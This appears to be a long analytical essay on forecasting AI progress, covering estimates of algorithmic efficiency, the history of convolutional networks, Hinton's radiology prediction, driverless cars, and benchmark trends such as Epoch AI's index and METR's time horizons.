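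A steady rise in efficiency is therefore weak evidence that new ideas are arriving steadily. One invention can produce years of smooth improvement as budgets grow, and a forecaster who credits that improvement to many small inventions will expect it to continue even if budgets stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the danger with an extreme model. Capability is usually assumed to equal the quality of algorithms, A, times training compute, T. In the extreme model it equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only while A is below T. If T stops growing, capability can never rise above T², whatever researchers invent. According to the appendix, Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong, but the networks they studied seem too small to support so strong a claim.

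The eight-month estimate also assumes that all developers in a given year have the same algorithms, an assumption Whitfill (2025) criticizes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers with better algorithms may choose to use more data or less, and the estimate then confuses the effect of the algorithms with the effect of the data. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the part of the loss due to limited data falls roughly as data to the power 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit had an exponent of about 0.04. Their method divides by this exponent, so the difference could inflate estimated progress about ninefold. Whitfill treats that calculation as a first pass, and it is uncertain whether the method overestimates or underestimates progress. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the method estimated 16.5% when developers with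 better algorithms used more data and 93% when they used less.

Ho has since called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but in the same Epoch AI article he guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, when better data and the later stages of training are included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure progress directly from models' benchmark results and also got a very wide range. Its data included too few comparable models to test whether gains depend on scale.

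Controlled experiments avoid Whitfill's problem, and a recent one gives a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two factors. All the recipes were transformers, so the 3.7 is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later changes helped small models little. But Gundlach and colleagues left better data out of their total, and it may have mattered more than the changes they counted. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering could be worth less for large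 models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text.

### Predictions from small runs

Kaplan's rule shows how small experiments can mislead. It came from models small enough that choices such as how to count the weights affected the result, and a forecaster relying on slopes in 2020 would have used the wrong ones. For two years, the rule led developers to train large models on too little data.

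*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that small models can be informative if researchers tune them far more thoroughly than usual, searching for good settings such as the size of the training steps. The team could not find a reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones. About 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28% for one with 134 million.

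They then tried to rediscover that transformers should rescale their units' values before each layer rather than after it, which had taken the field nearly three years to work out. They trained about 1,500 models with 4, 34 or 134 million weights. This took about as much compute as five runs of a model with a billion weights, because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. Rescaling before each layer did better in the range they tested and was easier to tune.

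The extrapolation was less clear. When Lourie and colleagues let the two curves level off at different losses, the older arrangement seemed to do better at sizes larger than any they had trained. They set this result aside because estimates of where a curve levels off are unreliable, and because a method that is hard to tune is worse in practice. Both are good reasons, but the team also knew in advance which arrangement was better. Their approach works only for changes to the model, because it relies on a link between loss and ability that breaks when the data changes.

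*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicted the advantage of a large mixture-of-experts model over an ordinary transformer before the model was trained. It used more than 300 trained models to work out how this advantage depends on compute and design, and found that it grew as a power law in compute. The resulting formula predicted a gain of more than 7 for a model with 17.5 billion weights, and the model achieved that gain once trained. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that this also casts doubt on the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. If the advantage keeps growing, progress relative to ordinary transformers wasn't zero.

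Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, needs a different curve because a success rate can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped one, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes as

r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, B sets how sharply the score rises, and C_mid is the compute at which half the improvement is reached. A method that improves quickly at first can have a low ceiling, so the best method in a short test may not be the best in a long one. Curves fitted to the first part of a training run closely matched the final results. That is encouraging, but predicting the rest of a run already under way is easier than predicting how a new idea will do in a much larger model.

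### Most unimpressive ideas stay unimpressive

Some valuable methods look mediocre when small, but many gains shrink as models grow, so small scale is often a poor excuse for a mediocre result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting a language model's weights. The inventors of these alternatives had typically claimed that they would make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The paper found that tuning only AdamW's step size could double its speed in a setup that several of the earlier studies had used for comparison. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast in models with 100 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion.

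*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar pattern for two other rules, which could beat AdamW in small models but scaled poorly. According to Epoch AI, a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Poor tuning can also make a method's advantage shrink as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the decline for matrix-preconditioned optimizers, the group that did best in Wen and colleagues' tests, and attributes consistent gains to transferring settings properly from small models to large ones. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), one method was competitive at medium scale but, with badly transferred step sizes, fell to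 0.70 times its rival's efficiency in the largest runs. A decline may therefore come from the method or only from its settings, and finding out which takes runs that use a lot of compute.

There is less evidence than one might expect for the opposite pattern, in which a new method does worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues looked for it in small language models of two sizes. Techniques that they expected to help only with more compute made the smaller model slightly worse and left the larger one about the same. This trend fits their theory, but the techniques didn't improve either model. Vision has clearer cases, such as transformers that did worse than convolutional networks when trained on a million images but better when trained on hundreds of millions.

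Even a fairly good test of slopes would mostly produce false alarms if methods with steeper slopes are rare. Suppose 2 in every 100 unimpressive ideas have a steeper slope, and a small-scale test detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag about 12 of the 100 ideas, and fewer than 2 of those would be worth scaling. These numbers are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that large changes of slope are uncommon. A sensible response to a promising slope is to test the method at ten times the scale, with equal tuning for the old method, and to wait for that result before forecasting a breakthrough.

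Growing budgets make a new method's value easier to see. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so researchers would need less skill to notice its value. Fast graphics chips may have made the value of convolutional networks easier to see in the same way, but somebody still had to try the old idea on the new hardware, and by then most vision researchers had spent years on other methods.

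## What did people expect of convolutional networks, and what did they change?

Most vision researchers underrated convolutional networks before 2012. Within about seven months of that year's contest, Google was using the winning network to search users' photographs. After the contest, many people wrongly expected networks that read images well to replace the people who read them for a living. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists by 2026 at the latest, but radiologists are still in short supply.

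Statements from the time are the best evidence of what people expected. In 2022 Hinton and LeCun each told VentureBeat that they had long been confident neural networks would succeed. But people misremember how sure they were, and journalists rarely interview those who were equally confident about methods that failed.

### Bets and forecasts before 2012

In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks trained with back-propagation worked well. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet against him, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton describes these written bets in his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*.

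Jackel lost because no such theory appeared, and Vapnik lost because people kept using the networks. *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2013) lists several commercial uses of the networks from those years, including handwriting recognition at Microsoft in the early 2000s and face detection at NEC in 2005. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an estimate that LeCun's cheque reader once handled more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. In Hinton's view, the real obstacles were computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small.

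LeCun made a more specific forecast in May 2008, in his slides for a *Panel on Shape Representation* at the *2008 International Workshop on Object Recognition*. He predicted that image recognition would converge on several stages of features, each tolerating more variation than the last, and that programs would have to learn all but the first stage. AlexNet had this structure four years later, and most of the field soon followed. But LeCun gave no date, and he thought one of the missing ingredients was a combination of learning with and without labels, whereas AlexNet needed only learning with labels.

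The same panel's slides also show why his colleagues had little reason to believe him. They give results on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in about a hundred categories, on which researchers typically trained with some 30 images per category:

| Method | Images recognised |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained only on labelled images | 20% |
| Convolutional network with filters learned without labels | 54% |
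| Hand-designed filters | 59% |
| Matching of hand-designed features between images | 73% |

Anyone choosing a method from this table would have avoided the kind of network that won four years later. But LeCun also tested a simpler system with one stage of filters, where replacing the usual S-shaped curve with one that took the absolute value of each filter's output raised accuracy from 16% to 51%. The network that scored 20% had used the S-shaped curve, so part of its failure may have come from a detail that was easy to change. AlexNet changed it by using ReLUs. Lack of data probably explains much of the rest. LeCun noted at the time that these networks worked well when there were few categories and many examples.

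By 2012, convolutional networks had much better results, but some reviewers were still unconvinced. LeCun reported in his 2013 slides that CVPR, a leading vision conference, rejected a paper by Clément Farabet and colleagues on labelling every part of a scene. Another major conference accepted the work the same year. LeCun thought vision researchers resisted learned features partly because so many of them designed features for a living. He may be right, but one rejection is weak evidence, since leading conferences reject most submissions. According to VentureBeat, the same CVPR included a paper in which Cireșan's group used convolutional networks to improve on the best results for several image collections.

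### Was the doubt reasonable?

The essayist gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that doubters were in an "epistemic trap". When computers are slow and data are scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program than from a general method that has to learn everything. The general method therefore attracts little funding, and nobody discovers the techniques that would make it work. Supercomputers could have run an impressive demonstration years before AlexNet, but finding the right techniques would have taken many failed attempts, and no one would pay for those without a demonstration. People escaped the trap only when a single graphics card became powerful enough that they could afford many failed attempts.

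Much of the history fits this account, including LeCun's 20% on Caltech-101. Following trends would not have helped much either. Gwern usually trusts trend graphs but can't recall one for neural networks that should have convinced a skeptic.

People in 1990 also could not have known how much computing power would be enough. If computers double in speed every two years, a thousandfold increase takes about 20 years and a millionfold increase about 40. In hindsight, Hinton said computers had been "thousands of times too slow", which would have pointed to the early 2010s, and Jeff Dean estimated a factor of a million, which would have pointed to about 2030.

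The trap describes neural networks in general better than it describes convolutional ones. Convolutional networks had knowledge about images built in, tied with the best rival methods at recognizing digits in 1998, and proved useful in banks. LeCun has some grounds to complain, as he does in Communications of the ACM, that researchers abandoned neural networks in the mid-1990s despite evidence that they worked.

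How reasonable the doubt was therefore depends on what people doubted and when. In 2008 it made sense to use hand-designed features for photographs. Vapnik's prediction that neural networks would disappear was much harder to justify, because nobody could yet test them on the computers of the next decade. By the end of 2011, after Cireșan's group had won contests in recognizing handwriting and traffic signs, a vision researcher with a graphics card had good reason to try a convolutional network on photographs.

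Gwern's argument is also a poor reason to back a neglected method today, since most methods that look unimpressive when small stay that way.

### Predictions after AlexNet

The *New York Times* article *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, November 2012) reported that Hinton thought deep learning would keep improving if people kept making it "bigger and faster". This was one of the best forecasts of the period. Error rates kept falling for years, and the approach spread far beyond images. The forecast was slightly too simple, because later ImageNet winners also needed new techniques such as residual connections. LeCun told Markoff that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed". His claim is harder to judge, because the earlier trend was very short and AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of it.

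The psychologist Gary Marcus was less impressed. He wrote in the *New Yorker* that month that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", where the moon stood for human-level AI. The word "necessarily" makes this almost impossible to refute. Marcus (2018) was more definite in *Deep Learning*. He acknowledged considerable progress in recognising speech and images, but argued that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. In 2022 he told VentureBeat that there had been little progress on language understanding or reasoning.

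Marcus was right that better image recognition would not produce human-level AI by itself. But his scepticism about deep learning's ability to handle language and reasoning looks badly mistaken in late 2026, when large neural networks do expert work in both. He could still argue that deep learning needed supplements, since these networks rely mainly on attention instead of convolution and often use other software as tools. Even so, they are much closer to Hinton's bigger and faster networks than to the hybrid systems Marcus recommended.

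Two years after the breakthrough, people outside the field could still overlook it. In xkcd's *Tasks* (2014), a webcomic published that September, a programmer says she needs a few hours to check whether a user took a photo in a national park, but "a research team and five years" to check whether the photo shows a bird. Google had put AlexNet into its photo service sixteen months earlier, and LeCun had already searched his own pictures for "bird". The photo-sharing site Flickr replied to the comic with a working program. Flickr's *Introducing* explains that the company already had the technology, after about a year of work on recognising more than 1,000 things.

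The five-year estimate in the xkcd comic would have been an excellent forecast in 2008. It was out of date by 2014, but the joke still worked because readers found the estimate plausible. A note attached to the comic describes the opposite mistake from the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a couple of undergraduates to get a computer to identify objects in one summer.

### Photographs and faces

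Photo search spread quickly partly because its mistakes did little harm. The results LeCun showed from his search for "bird" in June 2013 apparently included a picture of Samy Bengio, a fellow researcher. A similar mistake by a doctor or a driver could hurt someone. Google also needed no licence to offer the search, could deliver it to millions of users through software, and had no employees whose job was to label private photographs. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had a similar service in 2013.

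Convolutional networks recognized faces better than LeCun had expected. He told Communications of the ACM in 2019 that he had thought they would be good at telling cars from dogs, but not at fine distinctions such as those between faces. When he joined Facebook at the end of 2013, a small group there was already using them for faces. The following year the company described DeepFace, a network that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35% accuracy, compared with about 97.5% for people. By the time of the interview, LeCun considered the method completely standard. Markoff had predicted in 2012 that better face recognition would probably make surveillance cheaper and more common.

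These uses count as transformative in the sense that they made a new task possible, since nobody would have paid people to label billions of personal photos. They are therefore poor evidence of how quickly AI replaces workers.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Radiology looked easy to automate because its images were digital and much of the work was finding patterns in them. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, or ten at most, and ten years have now passed.

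The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the decade, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 open radiology jobs and had been trying to fill 1,470 of them for more than 60 days.

Training has expanded too. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) reports that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) gives a total of 1,478 for 2026, but this also includes interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures. With interventional posts included in both years, the total rose 5% from 2025. Fewer people applied in 2026. One radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement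 might put students off, but a single year's fall could have many causes.

So Hinton gave bad career advice. Specialist training takes five or six years, so someone who began it in 2016 would have finished in 2021 or 2022 and entered a profession with a growing shortage of radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) points out that the San Francisco Bay Area also has about 600 too few radiologic technologists for a labour market of its size. That shortage is less relevant because Hinton's forecast did not concern the work of technologists, who take the scans but don't interpret them.

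Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly, and says he meant only image analysis. On that narrower question he was partly right, and sooner than he expected. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a convolutional network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology. But most detect one condition in one type of scan. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total, although those conditions account for a minority of American scans.

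### From test results to patients

A model that does well on a collection of test images may do much worse in a hospital. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals other than the one that supplied the training data. Equipment differs between hospitals, and developers often leave out blurred or ambiguous images. Unusual cases also cause errors. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the scan.

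An earlier generation of software shows that wide use does not prove benefit. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which it helped radiologists find more cancers. The public insurer Medicare began paying for it in 2001, which brought radiologists about $7 extra per screening. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. In another experiment, specialists found barely half of the cancers with the software's prompts, while a separate group found 68% without them. Many of the specialists with prompts seem to have taken the absence of one as a sign that the breast was healthy.

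A large Swedish trial of modern AI, reported by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, had better results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in standard screening, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

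The share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, but the number found between screenings fell by only 12%. If the groups were equal in size and the standard group had 100 cancers, about 74 were found at screening and 26 later. The AI group would have had 12% fewer found later, or about 23. If those were 19.5% of its cancers, it had about 118 in total, of which screening found 95. Screening with AI therefore found about 21 more cancers but prevented only about 3 from turning up before the next screening. Some of the other 18 may have been slow-growing cancers that would have appeared much later or never caused harm. The trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancer, but weaker evidence that it improves women's health.

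The trial's interim results also showed a 44% reduction in the number of readings radiologists had to do, *ecancer* reported in January 2026. This was mainly because one radiologist instead of two read most of the AI group's mammograms. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to cut.

### Liability, regulation and the rest of the job

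Someone must take responsibility for the mistakes of even an accurate model. Mousa reports that diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once, and their contracts now often cover only scans that a doctor has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software work alone could lose its insurance cover and much of its income.

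Regulators also set a higher standard for software that works without a doctor. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few such products in use. It can be used only on adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it requires two sharp photographs of the back of the eye. If the images are poor, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Its maker agrees to compensate clinics for its errors if the clinics follow these rules. This arrangement is workable for one narrow test, but most of a radiologist's caseload is far more varied.

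Besides reading images, radiologists supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all the interpretation and their other work took as long as before, each scan would need 64% of the radiologist time it needs now. The number of scans would have to grow by about 56% to keep every radiologist busy (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

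Growth on that scale has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and none lost their jobs. Faster results made doctors more willing to order scans, and across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

The 36% figure is probably too low for the radiologists whom people imagine AI replacing. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the study counted meals, teaching and hands-on procedures as part of the working day. If a radiologist spends 60% of the day on images, the number of scans would have to increase by 150% to make up for fully automating that work. An increase that large is much less likely to happen soon.

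Demand has also grown for reasons unrelated to AI. Older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and doctors order some scans to protect themselves from lawsuits, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). AI could therefore already be saving some labour even though employment is rising. The rise refutes the claim that radiologists would be obsolete by now, but doesn't show how many there would have been without AI.

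Some of the barriers are starting to weaken. Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026) says that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast screenings in 32 countries without a radiologist's review. The US FDA has given a "breakthrough" designation to a program that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it is not an approval.

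Developers are also moving beyond models built for a single task. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes one of the first FDA-cleared chest X-ray products based on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The product checks for several kinds of abnormality, but its role is still to help a doctor find them.

### Driverless cars

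Reading road signs turned out to be a small part of driving. In 2011, Cireșan's network read them better than the best of 32 human volunteers, according to Markoff. His article the next year mentioned driving among the tasks that deep learning might soon make possible. In September 2012, before the ImageNet result, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years.

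Brin was nearly right in a very limited sense. In 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began giving rides to selected families near Phoenix, with an employee ready to take over. It opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. By April 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities, but eight years after Brin's deadline the service still reached only a small part of the country.

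Convolutional networks helped cars recognise what their cameras recorded, but a driverless car also has to predict what other people will do and choose a safe response. Many developers added laser sensors, radar and detailed maps. In 2022 LeCun told VentureBeat that other people had underestimated the difficulty but he had not. This is another recollection, so it is weaker evidence of his foresight than his slides from 2008.

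Rare events make safety hard to demonstrate as well as achieve. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, p per mile, their chance of covering n miles without a fatal accident would be about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which makes n about 300 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a single death to be 95% confident that its cars were no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years. The ImageNet contest, by contrast, needed only 100,000 test images. Simulations and data on minor crashes can shorten the testing, but regulators have to decide how far to trust them.

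One unusual accident can also set a company back by years. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

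### Two different kinds of forecast

Experts often underestimated what neural networks would eventually do and overestimated how soon they would replace people. Vapnik underestimated how long the networks would last, and LeCun underestimated what they could do with faces. Hinton predicted the networks' abilities very well in 2012, but he badly misjudged how soon they would replace people in 2016, when he knew far more about neural networks than about hospitals.

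The delays may be shorter for newer systems. Herpfer thinks radiologists are safe because automating one or two tasks gives doctors more time for the others, so the job survives until AI can do all of them. This argument was strong when each model answered one question about one type of scan. It weakens as a single system takes on more of the job, although insurers and regulators will still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

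## Has progress since 2012 been smooth or stepwise?

Progress has been fairly smooth on the broadest measures, though faster since about 2024. It has often been abrupt on particular tasks. In 2026, for example, AI resolved dozens of famous open problems in mathematics within six months. Smooth progress can produce such jumps because AI will usually fail at a task with many steps until it rarely makes mistakes at each step.

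### One scale for many benchmarks

The winning error rate on ImageNet fell by about a third each year after AlexNet, until the contest ended in 2017 with little error left to remove. A test that every good system passes can't show further progress, so tracking progress for longer requires combining several tests. Epoch AI combines 41 in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which compares students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The method assumes that

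expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A program then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose model A gets 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard one and got 50%. If the two benchmarks have the same slope, the formula implies that B would get 94% on the easy one. In this way the index can compare models from different years that never took the same test.

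The points have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026). Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score gives about 168 for November, which would put Fable 5.2 five or six months ahead of the trend.

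### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is estimated. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

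METR's curve has almost the same formula as Epoch AI's:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets the steepness. The logarithm of h replaces capability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. A straight line on an index like Epoch AI's therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. The main difference is that METR mostly measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

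The table shows how the time horizon has grown. GPT-4's figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), GPT-5's from METR's page, and the two Opus models' from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
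| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The last row comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

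That rate doesn't quite match the table. An increase from 1 hour in February 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.4 months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks. By May 2026 METR had warned that its older set could not reliably measure above 16 hours, because too few of the tasks were that long. The new set has much longer tasks.

An earlier change of tasks altered the measured rate of recent progress, even though the models were the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 barely moved, from 195.8 to 196.5 days.

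Other choices affect the length of the time horizons more than their growth rate. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when few people finished it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

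A steady doubling in time horizons may not mean steady progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's data and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, models have had to improve faster and faster to keep the doubling steady.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR warns that its tasks resemble what a new hire with no background could do, and that models do worse on messier ones. The gap between the extrapolations and the internal figures is a good reason not to read 27 hours as three days of an employee's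 work. It is weaker evidence about whether progress has been smooth, though Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did.

### What a step would look like

A step could appear on these graphs as either a jump or a bend. In a jump, one model is far above the trend line, and later models continue from there at the old pace. In a bend, the line becomes steeper without any single model standing out. AlexNet was a small jump, and the line became much steeper after it.

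AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the usual rate, so jumps are harder to achieve when the trend is steep. AlexNet was a four-year jump on the logarithmic scale. A four-year jump on the Epoch index would be about 56 points, more than the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. A ten-year jump, the least that AI Impacts calls substantial, would multiply time horizons by ten billion at the current rate, taking them from 27 hours to about 30 million years. A field advancing this fast could therefore change enormously in a year without a discontinuity by this measure.

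Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a jump when it came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. At one doubling every 131 days, that increase would take five and a half months, so the model was three months ahead of the trend. But Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is so wide because the model had solved most of METR's long tasks. That interval puts Opus 4.6 anywhere from two months behind the trend to more than a year ahead of it.

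Even with data on many models, a one-time jump in capabilities can be hard to distinguish from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data about unreleased models. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew the chart with a jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger model family, and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, which also fit the points well. METR argues against a jump alone, but outsiders can't check how much of each there was because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

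### Did reasoning models bend the curves?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens the steps that led to correct results. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. If reasoning was a breakthrough, the curves should steepen around then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress accelerated on three metrics but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. The three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. WeirdML V2 gives models no access to external tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on that kind of test. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

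The speedup is clearest where the new training works best, which makes reasoning a plausible cause. The date is less certain, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, tests for a single breakpoint where the slope changes, but a real acceleration might build up over a year or more. Developers also increased their budgets throughout.

The speedup may not extend to work that is hard to score. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Two tasks can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the steepest curves come from work that best suits the current method.

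### How smooth inputs give abrupt results

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. The same formula gives the number of steps it can complete half the time, which is a simple version of METR's time horizon:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length completed half the time |
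|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 steps |

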